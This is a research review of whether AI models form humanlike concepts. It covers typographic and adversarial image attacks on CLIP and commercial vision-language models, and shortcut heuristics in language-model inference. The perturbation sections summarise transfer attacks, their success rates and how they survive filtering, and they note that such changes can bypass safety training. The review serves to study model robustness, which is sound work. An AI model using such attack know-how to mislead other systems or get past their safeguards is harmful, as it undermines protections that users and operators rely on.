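### A confused concept or a poor choice of answer

Rohin Shah objected early on to the claim that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. He suggested in the Alignment Newsletter that CLIP may register an apple with a paper label, but that the test forces it to complete a caption with a single category. The commenter Gwern Branwen pointed him to informal demonstrations in which better-worded captions greatly reduced the errors. Shah took these to show that CLIP does know what it is looking at.

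That conclusion needs a further control. A caption such as "an apple with a label saying iPod" could score highest just because it mentions both things in the picture. CLIP would also have to score it above "an iPod with a label saying apple", which contains the same two names. If CLIP scored the two captions about equally, it would have detected both the apple and the word without representing which one was the object.

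The experiments on CLIP's internal parts support part of Shah's view more strongly. Switching off the reading heads doesn't settle the matter alone, because it stops the word from reaching the summary, and in an unaltered network the word might still have overwritten the apple. But Joseph and colleagues removed the text features at the last layer, after the word had entered the summary, and CLIP then recognised many more of the objects. Materzyńska and colleagues separated the word from the object even later, in the finished output. So for many pictures, information about the object survives and the word outweighs it. Waterbirds networks showed the same pattern with birds and backgrounds, and it favours a difference in weighting over a missing concept.

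People's concept of an apple supports the inference that a label does not change what an object is, but CLIP's concept still lacks this feature. With its reading heads switched off, CLIP classifies the labelled apple correctly because it processes text poorly, not because it represents the label as irrelevant. The repair shows that CLIP can recognise apples as people do when text doesn't interfere, but not that it distinguishes being an iPod from having "iPod" written on it.

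### Comparison with the Stroop effect

Misleading words affect people too. In the Stroop effect, named after a psychologist who published his experiments in 1935, people name the colour of a word's ink more slowly and make more mistakes when the word names a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. Reading is so practised that they can't stop doing it. Goh and colleagues cite Stroop's study in their article on CLIP.

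Even so, someone who blurts out "red" has not mistaken the colour of the ink. They can correct themselves and, if asked, report both the word and the colour. In Firestone's terms, the slip is a performance error.

Like people, CLIP has information about both the word and the object in its final summary, but it is worse at selecting the one the task calls for. Some of this difference comes from the test. People in a Stroop experiment know to ignore the word, whereas the prompt "A photo of a…" gives CLIP no such instruction. People can also take longer when the two conflict, while CLIP processes each picture once. Even without instructions, though, a person choosing between "apple" and "iPod" for the labelled apple would presumably pick "apple". These constraints may explain some of CLIP's errors, but they seem unlikely to explain why it chose "iPod" with near certainty.

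### Newer vision-language models

Vision-language models allow a fairer comparison, because a user can ask about the object or about the writing, but they are still vulnerable to typographic attacks. Hufe and colleagues cite several studies in which these attacks lowered the models' accuracy, got past their safety filters or diverted them from the user's task. One is Westerhoff and colleagues' SCAM (2025), a test of real-world typographic attacks.

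The repair that works in CLIP does much less for these models. Liu and colleagues tried it on three families of open models, Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, by locating the reading heads in each model's own image encoder and switching them off. They used RIO-Bench, a 2025 benchmark with 3,166 multiple-choice questions at each of four levels, one without an attack and three with attacks of increasing difficulty.

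Switching off the selected heads modestly raised accuracy under attack for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL. For the InternVL3.5 model that the researchers examined most closely, the number of correct answers changed by no more than three at any attack level. Switching off randomly chosen heads helped about as much on the easy and medium attacks. The choice of heads mattered only on the hard attacks, where the difference was 28 questions, or about 0.9 percentage points.

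One reason may be that these models do not depend on a single summary. Many of them pass every patch of the picture to the language model, so the letters can reach it even if the summary contains no trace of them. InternVL3.5 was also more resistant to attacks before any repair, so there was less to fix. When Liu and colleagues repeated their search on it, they found substantially different heads in the deepest layers they examined, so it may not have a small set of heads responsible for reading. The evidence that CLIP recognises the apple but gives the word too much weight therefore doesn't automatically apply to these models.

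## Perturbation tests on current vision-language models

Typographic attacks mislead a model with words that anyone can read. Much fainter changes to a picture still mislead vision-language models, including ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered in August 2026. Some researchers use such changes to bypass a model's safety training, but the tests relevant to concepts are those in which a model describes a picture.

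These tests avoid the fixed list of answers that worried Firestone, because vision-language models generate free-form text. A model could describe a perturbed image as a dog with strange speckling, as a person might.

### Success rates on commercial models

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) paired 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen target pictures. They changed each colour value in a photograph by at most 16/255, to make five openly available image encoders represent the photograph much as they represent its target. Three of the encoders were versions of CLIP. They did not use the commercial models to compute the perturbations, so every success on those models is a case of transfer.

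Each commercial model then described the altered photograph and the target in at most 25 words. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a rating of at least 0.5 as a success. For example, if the photograph shows a dog and the target shows a street market, the attack succeeds when the model describes the altered photograph and the target similarly.

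In August 2026 they compared their method with two earlier ones on five recent models:

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

A lenient judge probably did not inflate these rates by much. An older method called COA succeeded only 0.1% of the time on six slightly earlier commercial models, with the same judge and the same limit on the perturbation. So GPT-4o, the judge, almost never rates descriptions of two unrelated pictures as similar. Success also depended very little on how similar the original photograph and its target were.

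Most successes can't have been borderline either. For Claude Opus 5, the average rating over all 1,000 pairs was 0.592. The 24.4% of attacks that failed scored somewhere between 0 and 0.5, so the average rating of the successful ones must lie between

(0.592 − 0.244 × 0.5) / 0.756 ≈ 0.62 and 0.592 / 0.756 ≈ 0.78

GPT-4o is instructed to score descriptions of the same subject 0.5 to 0.7 if they differ in perspective or leave out details, and 0.7 to 0.8 if they agree in their core meaning.

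However, the model may have recognised the dog even in a case that counts as a success. GPT-4o is also instructed to keep the rating high if one description adds something that doesn't contradict the other. "A dog beside a busy market stall" could therefore count as a success, although the model would have recognised the dog and added a market that wasn't there.

The rates also depend as much on the attack as on the model. Three groups attacked GPT-5.4 with the same limit of 16/255. Jia and colleagues succeeded 67.2% of the time. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 44.5%, and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.2%. All three groups also ran an older method, M-Attack, and those results were much closer together, at 21.9%, 23.4%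 and 29.1%. So the measurements seem fairly repeatable, but a low rate may just mean that nobody has yet found a better attack. The low rates of the older methods on GPT-5.6 are an example.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report even higher rates on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They reached up to 93% without querying the tested model and up to 97% when they used its answers to help guide the attack. These are their best results, so they aren't directly comparable with the other groups' averages.

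### Filtering the pictures first

Jia and colleagues also tested whether simple image processing removes the effect, using 100 pairs and the six earlier commercial models. Without processing, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time. Saving the picture as a compressed JPEG file lowered this to 80.3%, and replacing each pixel with the median of the 3 by 3 block around it lowered it to 60.5%. The most effective method, a network trained to clean up altered pictures, lowered it to 58.7%.

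On the full thousand pairs, the same attack on the same six models succeeded only 75.0% of the time. The smaller sample may have been unusually easy, or the attack may have suited it because the researchers also chose their settings on samples of 100 pairs. The drops are therefore more informative than the rates.

More than half of the attacks survived every filter, unlike the fragile perturbations that Crawford and colleagues traced to quirks of one network. The attacks are therefore more likely to contain a pattern that the models treat as a sign of the target.

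### Whether newer models are more robust

In Jia and colleagues' results, success rates changed only slightly from one model generation to the next. They fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, and from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol. They rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. These figures may not hold for newer models.

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger improvement in *On Success and Simplicity*, published in July. They altered pictures by at most 2/255, replaced one word in each caption, and asked models whether the picture and caption matched. Their attack succeeded about 72% of the time on the small versions of GPT-4.1 (Nano and Mini), but 34.6% on GPT-5 Nano and 49.5% on GPT-5 Mini. Three other attacks also worked less well on the GPT-5 models, so the difference doesn't depend on one method. But the improvement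 didn't continue steadily. The attack succeeded 56.4% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 45.2% on GPT-5.5, which are both larger and newer.

The two studies measure different things, and Ren and colleagues' test is weaker evidence about perception. Changing the caption had more effect than changing the picture. When they attacked CLIP with perturbations made using another model, altering only the pictures spoiled 8.3% of the matches CLIP had originally got right, compared with 29.2% for altering only the captions. They limited the number of replaced words but not what the new words could mean. If a new word makes the caption false, rejecting the match is correct, but the test counts it as a successful attack. Part of the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 could therefore come from how strictly each model matches captions to pictures.

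### What people would see in these pictures

The argument about concepts also needs people to go on describing the altered dog as a dog. A limit of 16/255 is large enough for the change to be faintly visible, especially in smooth areas such as a clear sky. Jia and colleagues illustrate the appearance of their pictures with three examples and give each one's peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. If r is the typical (root-mean-square) change in brightness steps, then

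PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

Their three values range from 29.8, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 steps, to 32.5, which corresponds to about 6. These values do not measure image quality over the whole set.

People would probably still name the right object, as they usually did when Veerabadran and colleagues perturbed images by up to 16 steps. But those perturbations came from different networks, and the new attacks could add faint traces of the target that people can detect.

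The same kind of paired comparison would help here, with one version of the dog photograph perturbed towards a market and the other towards a bathroom. If people picked the first as looking more like a market far more often than chance, the models would be responding to something that people also perceive but give little weight. If people did no better than chance, the case for a nonhuman pattern would be much stronger.

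### Transfer as evidence of shared features

The most interesting result for the natural abstraction hypothesis is that these perturbations transfer between models. In early experiments, a perturbation often counted as transferring if it caused any error in the second model. Here the second model has to describe one particular scene. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, a single altered picture led six commercial models to describe the same market scene, whether they were asked to describe the picture or to answer questions about it. A pattern that indicates a market to CLIP must therefore indicate something very similar to the other models.

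It is tempting to conclude that machines are converging with one another on features that people don't use. But the attacks are designed to find whatever the encoders share, even if they share little. Suppose that each encoder is most sensitive to changes in a certain direction. Part of this direction is common to all encoders and has squared length c. The rest has squared length 1 − c, is specific to that encoder, and is at right angles to the specific parts of the others. Averaging the directions of M encoders keeps the common part but reduces the squared length of the rest to (1 − c)/M. The common part's share of the average is then

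c / (c + (1 − c)/M)

If c is 0.1, this share is 10% with one encoder, 25% with three and about 36% with five. An attacker with several encoders can therefore find a common direction even when 90% of each encoder's sensitivity is specific to that encoder.

When Yuan and colleagues' attack used three versions of CLIP, it succeeded 44.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. With only one version, the rates were 6%, 23% and 14%. So most of what misleads a single encoder seems to be specific to it. The high success rates with three versions show that shared features exist, but not that they make up most of what the models use.

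Nie and colleagues measured more directly how much the encoders have in common. They ran 1,000 ordinary photographs through two versions of CLIP and the encoders of two open vision-language models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. For each layer they collected the results in a table with one row per photograph, and compared two tables X and Y using a measure called centred kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

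Each column is first shifted so that its mean is zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if both encoders arrange the photographs in the same pattern, ignoring rotation and overall size, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

The largest version of CLIP and InternVL-3.5 were more similar in some late layers than in their final ones. An attack that used several late layers transferred much better than older attacks that used only the final layer, though it included other improvements. This supports the idea that transfer depends on shared representations. But the encoders could arrange ordinary photographs similarly because they all detect dogs and markets by humanlike features, so we can't tell from this measure whether people use the shared features.

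Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show ten of the encoders focusing on different parts of the same picture. This is only one picture, but it is a reminder that two models can give the same wrong description while processing the image differently.

### A shared type of encoder

Perturbations may also transfer between models because the models use similar image encoders. Most vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model, which uses the encoder's output to write the answer. Jia and colleagues note that many such models use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP. If two companies start from similar encoders, their products will share weaknesses, and transfer between those products would not show that independent learners converge.

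Companies don't publish the design of their commercial models' visual systems, so outsiders can't check this directly, but open models allow a partial test. Yuan and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP alone and tried them on six open models, whose encoders came from the CLIP, SigLIP and AIMv2 families. Success rates ranged from 28.0% on Gemma 3 27B to 87.1% on GLM-4.6V, and were at least 57% on every model except Gemma. A shared encoder can't explain all of this transfer, because the attack worked across encoder families. Similar training might explain it, since SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from captioned pictures, and Li and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on the training method.

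Even the 28% for Gemma may be too high. Four weak attacks succeeded on 9% to 16% of pictures for Gemma, but on at most 2% for the other five open models. GPT-4o may rate Gemma's descriptions as similar more readily because of how they are worded, in which case some of the 28% would be chance matches. These shared features do not mislead every model equally.

A cleaner test would connect the same language model to two image encoders, one trained with captions and one without, and attack both versions with perturbations computed on CLIP. If both versions described the market, different kinds of learner would share the feature. If only the version trained with captions did, the result would be stronger evidence about learning from captions than about convergence in general.

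### A sound concept and a false report

The split between encoder and language model also suggests that the language model may have a good concept of a dog but get incorrect input from the encoder. Someone told over the phone that a photograph of a dog shows a market would also describe a market, and nobody would conclude that they don't know what a dog is.

Yuan and colleagues' tests of reasoning fit this explanation. Letting the models reason before answering changed the success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. They infer that the error occurs in perception, before reasoning begins, so the models can reason only from corrupted evidence. Nie and colleagues also found that more reasoning did not reliably defend against the attack and sometimes made it more effective.

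This is suggestive but not conclusive, because more reasoning might also fail to help if the language model itself treated the pattern as a sign of a market. A more informative test would be to fit a simple classifier to the encoder's output, as Hufe and colleagues did to find written words in CLIP, and see whether it can still detect the dog. If it could, the language model would have received the evidence it needed but relied on something else. If it couldn't, the error would come from the encoder.

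If the encoder misrepresents the image, that would be close to the sensory difference that the commenter on Krueger's post thought might be fixable, and in principle a company could replace the encoder. There is limited evidence that this would work. Ren and colleagues attacked two versions of CLIP built to resist perturbations and turned 64.6% and 52.2% of their correct matches into errors, compared with 52.5% for ordinary CLIP. But the attack also changed the captions, and a more robust image encoder doesn't protect against that.

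Tracing these errors to the encoder doesn't show that the whole system's concept is humanlike, though, because the system relies heavily on the encoder to classify pictures. A person who knew every fact about dogs but described some plainly visible ones as markets would have a good verbal concept of a dog and a poor visual one. The perturbation tests show a fault in the system's visual concept, and they don't test what the language model has learned about dogs from text.

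## Heuristics in language models' inference

The perturbation tests use images, so they do not show what a language model has learned from text. Researchers can test this by giving a model two sentences and asking whether the second follows from the first. Answering correctly and reliably seems to require a concept of entailment, meaning some grasp of what must be true if something else is.

In natural language inference, a model labels how two sentences are related. The first is the premise, and the second is the conclusion (papers usually call it the hypothesis). The label is "entailment" if the conclusion must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it can't be, and "neutral" if it could be true or false. If the premise is that two dogs are running through a field, the label is "entailment" for the conclusion that there are animals outdoors, and "neutral" for the conclusion that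 the dogs are chasing a stick.

### Answering from the conclusion alone

The two best-known datasets for this task are SNLI and MultiNLI. To build them, researchers showed premises to online workers, who wrote one conclusion for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the conclusions without the premises. It still labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

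The workers had left clues because they wrote quickly and fell into habits. To contradict a premise, they often added "not" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For a neutral conclusion they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". "Cat" often signalled a contradiction, probably because so many of the premises described pictures of dogs. Gururangan and colleagues found such words by calculating

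PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

This is zero if the word is as common with that label as it is overall. If a third of the conclusions are contradictions and a word appears only in those, the value is log 3.

They then tested three stronger models that read both sentences. The best one labelled 86.5% of SNLI correctly, but only 72.7% of the items that the word-counting classifier got wrong. That is still about twice the score from guessing, so the model was doing more than spotting cue words, but it was worse at judging inferences than its overall score suggested.

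*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the same check to ten datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), a model that saw only the conclusions did better on six of them than always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues even in data that language models had written.

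### The doctor and the actor

A model could use these cues to do well without judging entailment, but the cues alone don't show which rule a particular model uses. To find out, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test called HANS, described in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. In one item, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the conclusion is "The doctor paid the actor". Every content word in the conclusion also appears in the premise, but in the premise the actor pays the doctor, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

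A model that uses the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever all the conclusion's words appear in the premise will get this item wrong, but it will get "The actor paid the doctor" right. HANS has 30,000 items built from templates. The conclusion follows in only half of them, but the shortcut gives "entailment" for all of them.

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 items in MultiNLI's training set that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the contradicting items have a negation in the premise, so a model could handle those with a separate rule about "not".

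BERT, a leading language model of the time, labelled 84% of MultiNLI's test items correctly after training on that dataset. On HANS it did very well when the conclusion followed and very badly when it did not:

| What tempts the model | Example of a conclusion that doesn't follow | BERT, conclusion follows | BERT, conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the words recur | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
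| The conclusion is an unbroken string from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| The conclusion is a complete clause in the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

The model scored 0% on passive sentences like the one about the doctor. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the 0% score means that the model was following a rule.

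People didn't make this kind of error. Ninety-five online participants averaged 76% accuracy, and did about equally well when the conclusion followed (75%) and when it didn't (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%. The researchers had excluded another 105 participants for failing very easy control questions, so the 76% comes from people who were paying attention.

### What BERT learned from more examples

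BERT probably already had the grammatical ability that the inference task required. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same version of BERT did well on grammatical tests that require telling subjects from objects. They think training on MultiNLI probably did not erase this ability, and suggest that the dataset's examples did not make clear how grammar bears on inference.

When researchers added 30,000 items like those in HANS to BERT's training data, its score on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Similarly, networks that recognised birds by their backgrounds stopped doing so after researchers refitted the last layer. But in the HANS experiment, researchers retrained all of BERT, which gave it more opportunity to learn something new.

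In one experiment, the passive sentences added to BERT's training data all had conclusions that followed, and BERT then scored 0% on passives whose conclusions didn't follow. In another, the added passives all had conclusions that didn't follow, and BERT scored 0% on passives whose conclusions did. Both times, BERT gave the new passives the label it had seen on similar ones, whereas a model that understood who did what to whom would not need examples of both kinds.

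BERT did generalize from the extra training in other ways. It learned that "The senators mentioned the artist" doesn't entail "The artist mentioned the senators", although none of the added examples were of that type. The extra training also raised its accuracy from 28% to 73% on short comparisons whose conclusions didn't follow, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. These comparisons came from another dataset, with different words and a construction that HANS doesn't contain.

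### Scores of larger models

BERT still fails when researchers repeat the experiment. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a newly trained BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on HANS items where the conclusion uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it.

Larger models do much better. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, found that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS without special training for the task, compared with 52% for BERT. GPT-4o's score is above the average for the online participants but below the linguists. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and doesn't reason at length before it answers, so newer models may well score higher.

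A higher score on HANS doesn't always mean better inference. Min and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score to 87% by adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt. They think the score rose because the diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made the model answer "no" more often. Adding the diagrams lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI from 91% to 75%.

The errors that remain on MultiNLI may be quite humanlike. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 items on which Llama 3.1 405B's answer differed from the benchmark's label. All 40 left some room for interpretation. On one item, 31 of 100 people had given the same answer as the model.

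Models can also do fairly well when much of a test item's meaning is removed. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted the nouns from test items and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. On MultiNLI, GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on MultiNLI, kept 72%. On ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to defeat language models, the three large models and a larger version of RoBERTa kept only 23% to 26%. These figures don't distinguish shortcuts from sensible guesses, since a person could also answer some items from the remaining verbs and negations.

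One reason for the improvement is that most current models haven't trained on the dataset with the answers attached, so they can't learn its quirks. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, contains an accidental cue of this kind. In four of its languages, an item's length predicts the right answer 72% to 90% of the time. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed little sign of using this cue. They were between 9.6 percentage points less accurate and 5.6 points more accurate on items where the cue was right.

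### Familiar conclusions

A language model can learn misleading habits from ordinary text even if it never trained on an inference dataset. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether models affirm an inference just because its conclusion appeared in their training data. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this bias comes from a model's general training, unlike the cues in SNLI, which come from faults in the dataset.

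To separate memory from inference, McKenna and colleagues did the following:

1. They asked each model whether a conclusion was true, false or unknown, without giving it a premise. "George Bush is a politician from Texas" is the kind of statement a model recognises as true.
2. They replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail that he is a politician.
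3. They asked the model whether the new premise entailed the old conclusion.

The right answer for the altered items was almost always "no", regardless of how familiar the conclusion was. But the models wrongly answered "yes" about twice as often if they had called the conclusion true in the first step. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. In a manual check, the conclusion did follow in about 10% of the altered items, which seems too few to explain a doubling.

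In another experiment, they kept the inference and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same holds for Helsinki and apples. The table shows how often each model affirmed inferences that really were valid:

| Names in both sentences | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9% | 75.7% | 50.8% |
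| Random rare names | 63.8% | 66.5% | 58.7% |
| Random common names | 53.7% | 55.3% | 52.4% |

A model with a concept of entailment should give the same answer in every row, because the names don't affect the logic. McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to retrieve memorized information. The models did worse with common names than with rare ones, which fits this explanation, since a model has been trained on more text about Helsinki and the statement about apples is therefore more unexpected.

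The models were also more likely to accept an inference when the premise used a rarer phrase than the conclusion. This is often a good guide in ordinary language, because specific words are rarer than general ones and entail them, as sprinting entails running but not the reverse. When the premises were random and placeholders replaced names, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "yes" wrongly if the premise had the rarer phrase.

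These habits account for much of the models' success, but perhaps not all of it. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, PaLM scored 79.1 when familiarity pointed to the right answer and 31.5 when it pointed to the wrong one. With placeholders, the scores were 58.1 and 46.6. McKenna and colleagues say the remaining performance could come from other biases or from a real ability to infer. All three models are old, but the researchers report the same errors in GPT-4.

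### Belief-driven errors in people

People also accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, as psychologists have found since at least the 1980s. One such argument is that all whales breathe air and all mammals breathe air, so all whales are mammals. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the same form would prove that all whales are birds. Psychologists call the influence of subject matter on reasoning a content effect.

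*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), by Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, compared people and models on three tasks: natural language inference, judging whether syllogisms are valid, and the Wason selection task, in which participants choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. On all three, both people and models were more accurate when the content supported the logical inference.

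A shortcut can be humanlike. The overlap rule in BERT and the familiarity bias in GPT-3.5 both produce wrong answers about entailment, but only the familiarity bias resembles a common human error. By this report's definition of a humanlike concept, a model whose judgments never depended on belief would be less humanlike than one that sometimes made the errors people make.

A competition in 2026 rewarded the opposite quality. It asked systems to judge whether arguments were valid and scored them, as *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains, by

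score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where CE measures how much the believability of the content influences the answers. A CE of 1 lowers the score by about 41%. This is sensible if the aim is a reliable tool, but the winner need not have humanlike concepts. One entrant, described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), used a language model to translate the argument into logical formulas and a separate theorem prover to check them. The prover can't be swayed by whales, but its judgment tells us little about the language model's own concept.

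The resemblance between people and models also has limits. People can usually set their beliefs aside, at least for simple arguments, when someone explains the task and they have time to think. McKenna and colleagues told their models to ignore what they had memorized, but the instruction made little difference.

### Probable answers

Language models are also influenced by how likely a piece of text is. They learn by predicting the next word in text from the internet, and *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that this should affect their performance even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. Making an acronym, for example, means taking the first letter of each word, whether the result is a common word or nonsense. The paper predicts that models will still do better when the right answer is a likely string of text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is likely.

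OpenAI's o1, released in 2024 and trained to reason before answering, still shows this weakness. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that o1 was much less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task was, but that both the frequency of the task and the probability of the answer still influenced it. This may be because a model also generates its reasoning word by word, so it can make mistakes there by favoring likely text.

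If a model forms acronyms correctly when they spell likely words but makes mistakes when they don't, it has some version of the rule, and its mistakes look more like a fault in performance than a missing concept. A person copying an unusual word may also write a more familiar one by mistake. But people rarely fail at such a simple task when they are careful, so the size of the effect matters.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

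School arithmetic problems can also be reworded without changing their logic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from a popular test into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The accuracy of one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, differed by about 15 percentage points between its best and worst sets of versions. For GPT-4o, the drop from the originals was negligible.

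GSM-Symbolic also tests models on math problems with an added clause that seems relevant but isn't. For example, a question about how many apples someone picked might mention that five of them were small. These clauses lowered accuracy by as much as 65%. The paper suggests that the models match problems to solution steps they have seen in training and can't do "genuine logical reasoning".

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute the first of these results. A score on 100 original problems depends partly on luck. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each one, its score has a standard deviation of

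√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 problems

so a drop of three or four points could easily be chance. They reran 20 of the open models and fitted, for each model,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · V + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 1 for a changed version and 0 for an original, and u is how easy the problem's template is for the model. Including u keeps 50 versions of one problem from counting as 50 independent pieces of evidence. The effect of changing the problem, b, was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

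They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem, which roughly measures how many digits a model has to handle. Once they controlled for this total, the effect disappeared in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, it also lost significance under all four alternative prompts.

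This weakens the claim that the models had merely memorised the problems but doesn't refute it, because a real effect can fall short of statistical significance with only 100 templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues could point out that most of the models changed in the same direction, but all the models solved the same problems, so larger numbers in those problems could have lowered many scores at once.

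Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses, which are the stronger evidence of a shortcut. A model that uses every number it sees will do well on ordinary school problems, because these rarely include an unneeded number. Distracting statements affect some models much less than others, though. In one test in *First Heuristic Then Rational* (2024), a distracting statement lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 81.6% to 64.5%, but GPT-4's only from 85.5% to 84.2%. We would also need to know how often schoolchildren make the same error before calling it nonhuman, and many probably do make it.

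### What a heuristic looks like inside a model

These experiments all infer a model's rule from its answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues looked for the rules directly in the units that a language model uses for arithmetic. They concluded that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure for adding.

Each heuristic is a unit that raises the scores of answers with some simple property. One such unit raised the scores of "5", "005" and "05" the most, and the researchers classed it as responding to results between 4 and 6. Such units could combine to produce a correct answer. If a model has to add 47 and 36, for example, one unit might raise the scores of answers in the eighties and another might raise the scores of answers that end in 3. Neither unit can add, but 83 is the only answer whose score both units raise.

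It is hard to say whether such a model has the concept of addition. It adds many numbers correctly, and people also use heuristics, such as estimating the size of an answer or checking its last digit. But most people also know a procedure that works for numbers of any length, while a collection of heuristics may fail on numbers that none of them covers. This might be one reason models do worse on school problems with larger numbers. By Freiesleben's standard, a child can have learned addition in part, so the model would have part of the concept.

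Language models seem to use a more general mechanism for logical arguments. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reports that a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues (not the Kim who studied cue-conflict images) found that language models learn ways of reasoning that don't depend on content. But these are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world, so believable conclusions can still mislead them. If this is right, the models have something like a concept of validity, and their beliefs interfere with it.

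### A missing concept or an unreliable one

The best-supported conclusion is that BERT lacked a concept of entailment after training on MultiNLI. It scored far below chance on examples where the overlap rule failed, and extra training on passives led it to associate passives with a label. It had learned some of the grammar that entailment depends on, but a model can represent who paid whom without using that information to decide what follows.

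Larger models look more like people who have the concept but don't always apply it. One sign is that they respond to the right evidence. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) removed a passage that supported an answer, and its models' confidence in that answer fell in 90% to 97% of cases. The average fall was between 0.29 and 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding an irrelevant sentence changed confidence by less than 0.015 on average. The paper tested only its own models, trained to give accurate probabilities, so other models may respond less well.

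Letting a model reason before it answers is a more direct test. If it then corrects itself, it must have had at least the means to work out the answer. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested inferences with words such as "if" and "might". One invalid inference was to conclude that it rained from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet". Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.7% and the smaller GPT-4o mini's from 75.3% to 88.8%. This closed the gap between them, so much of the smaller model's disadvantage came from answering immediately.

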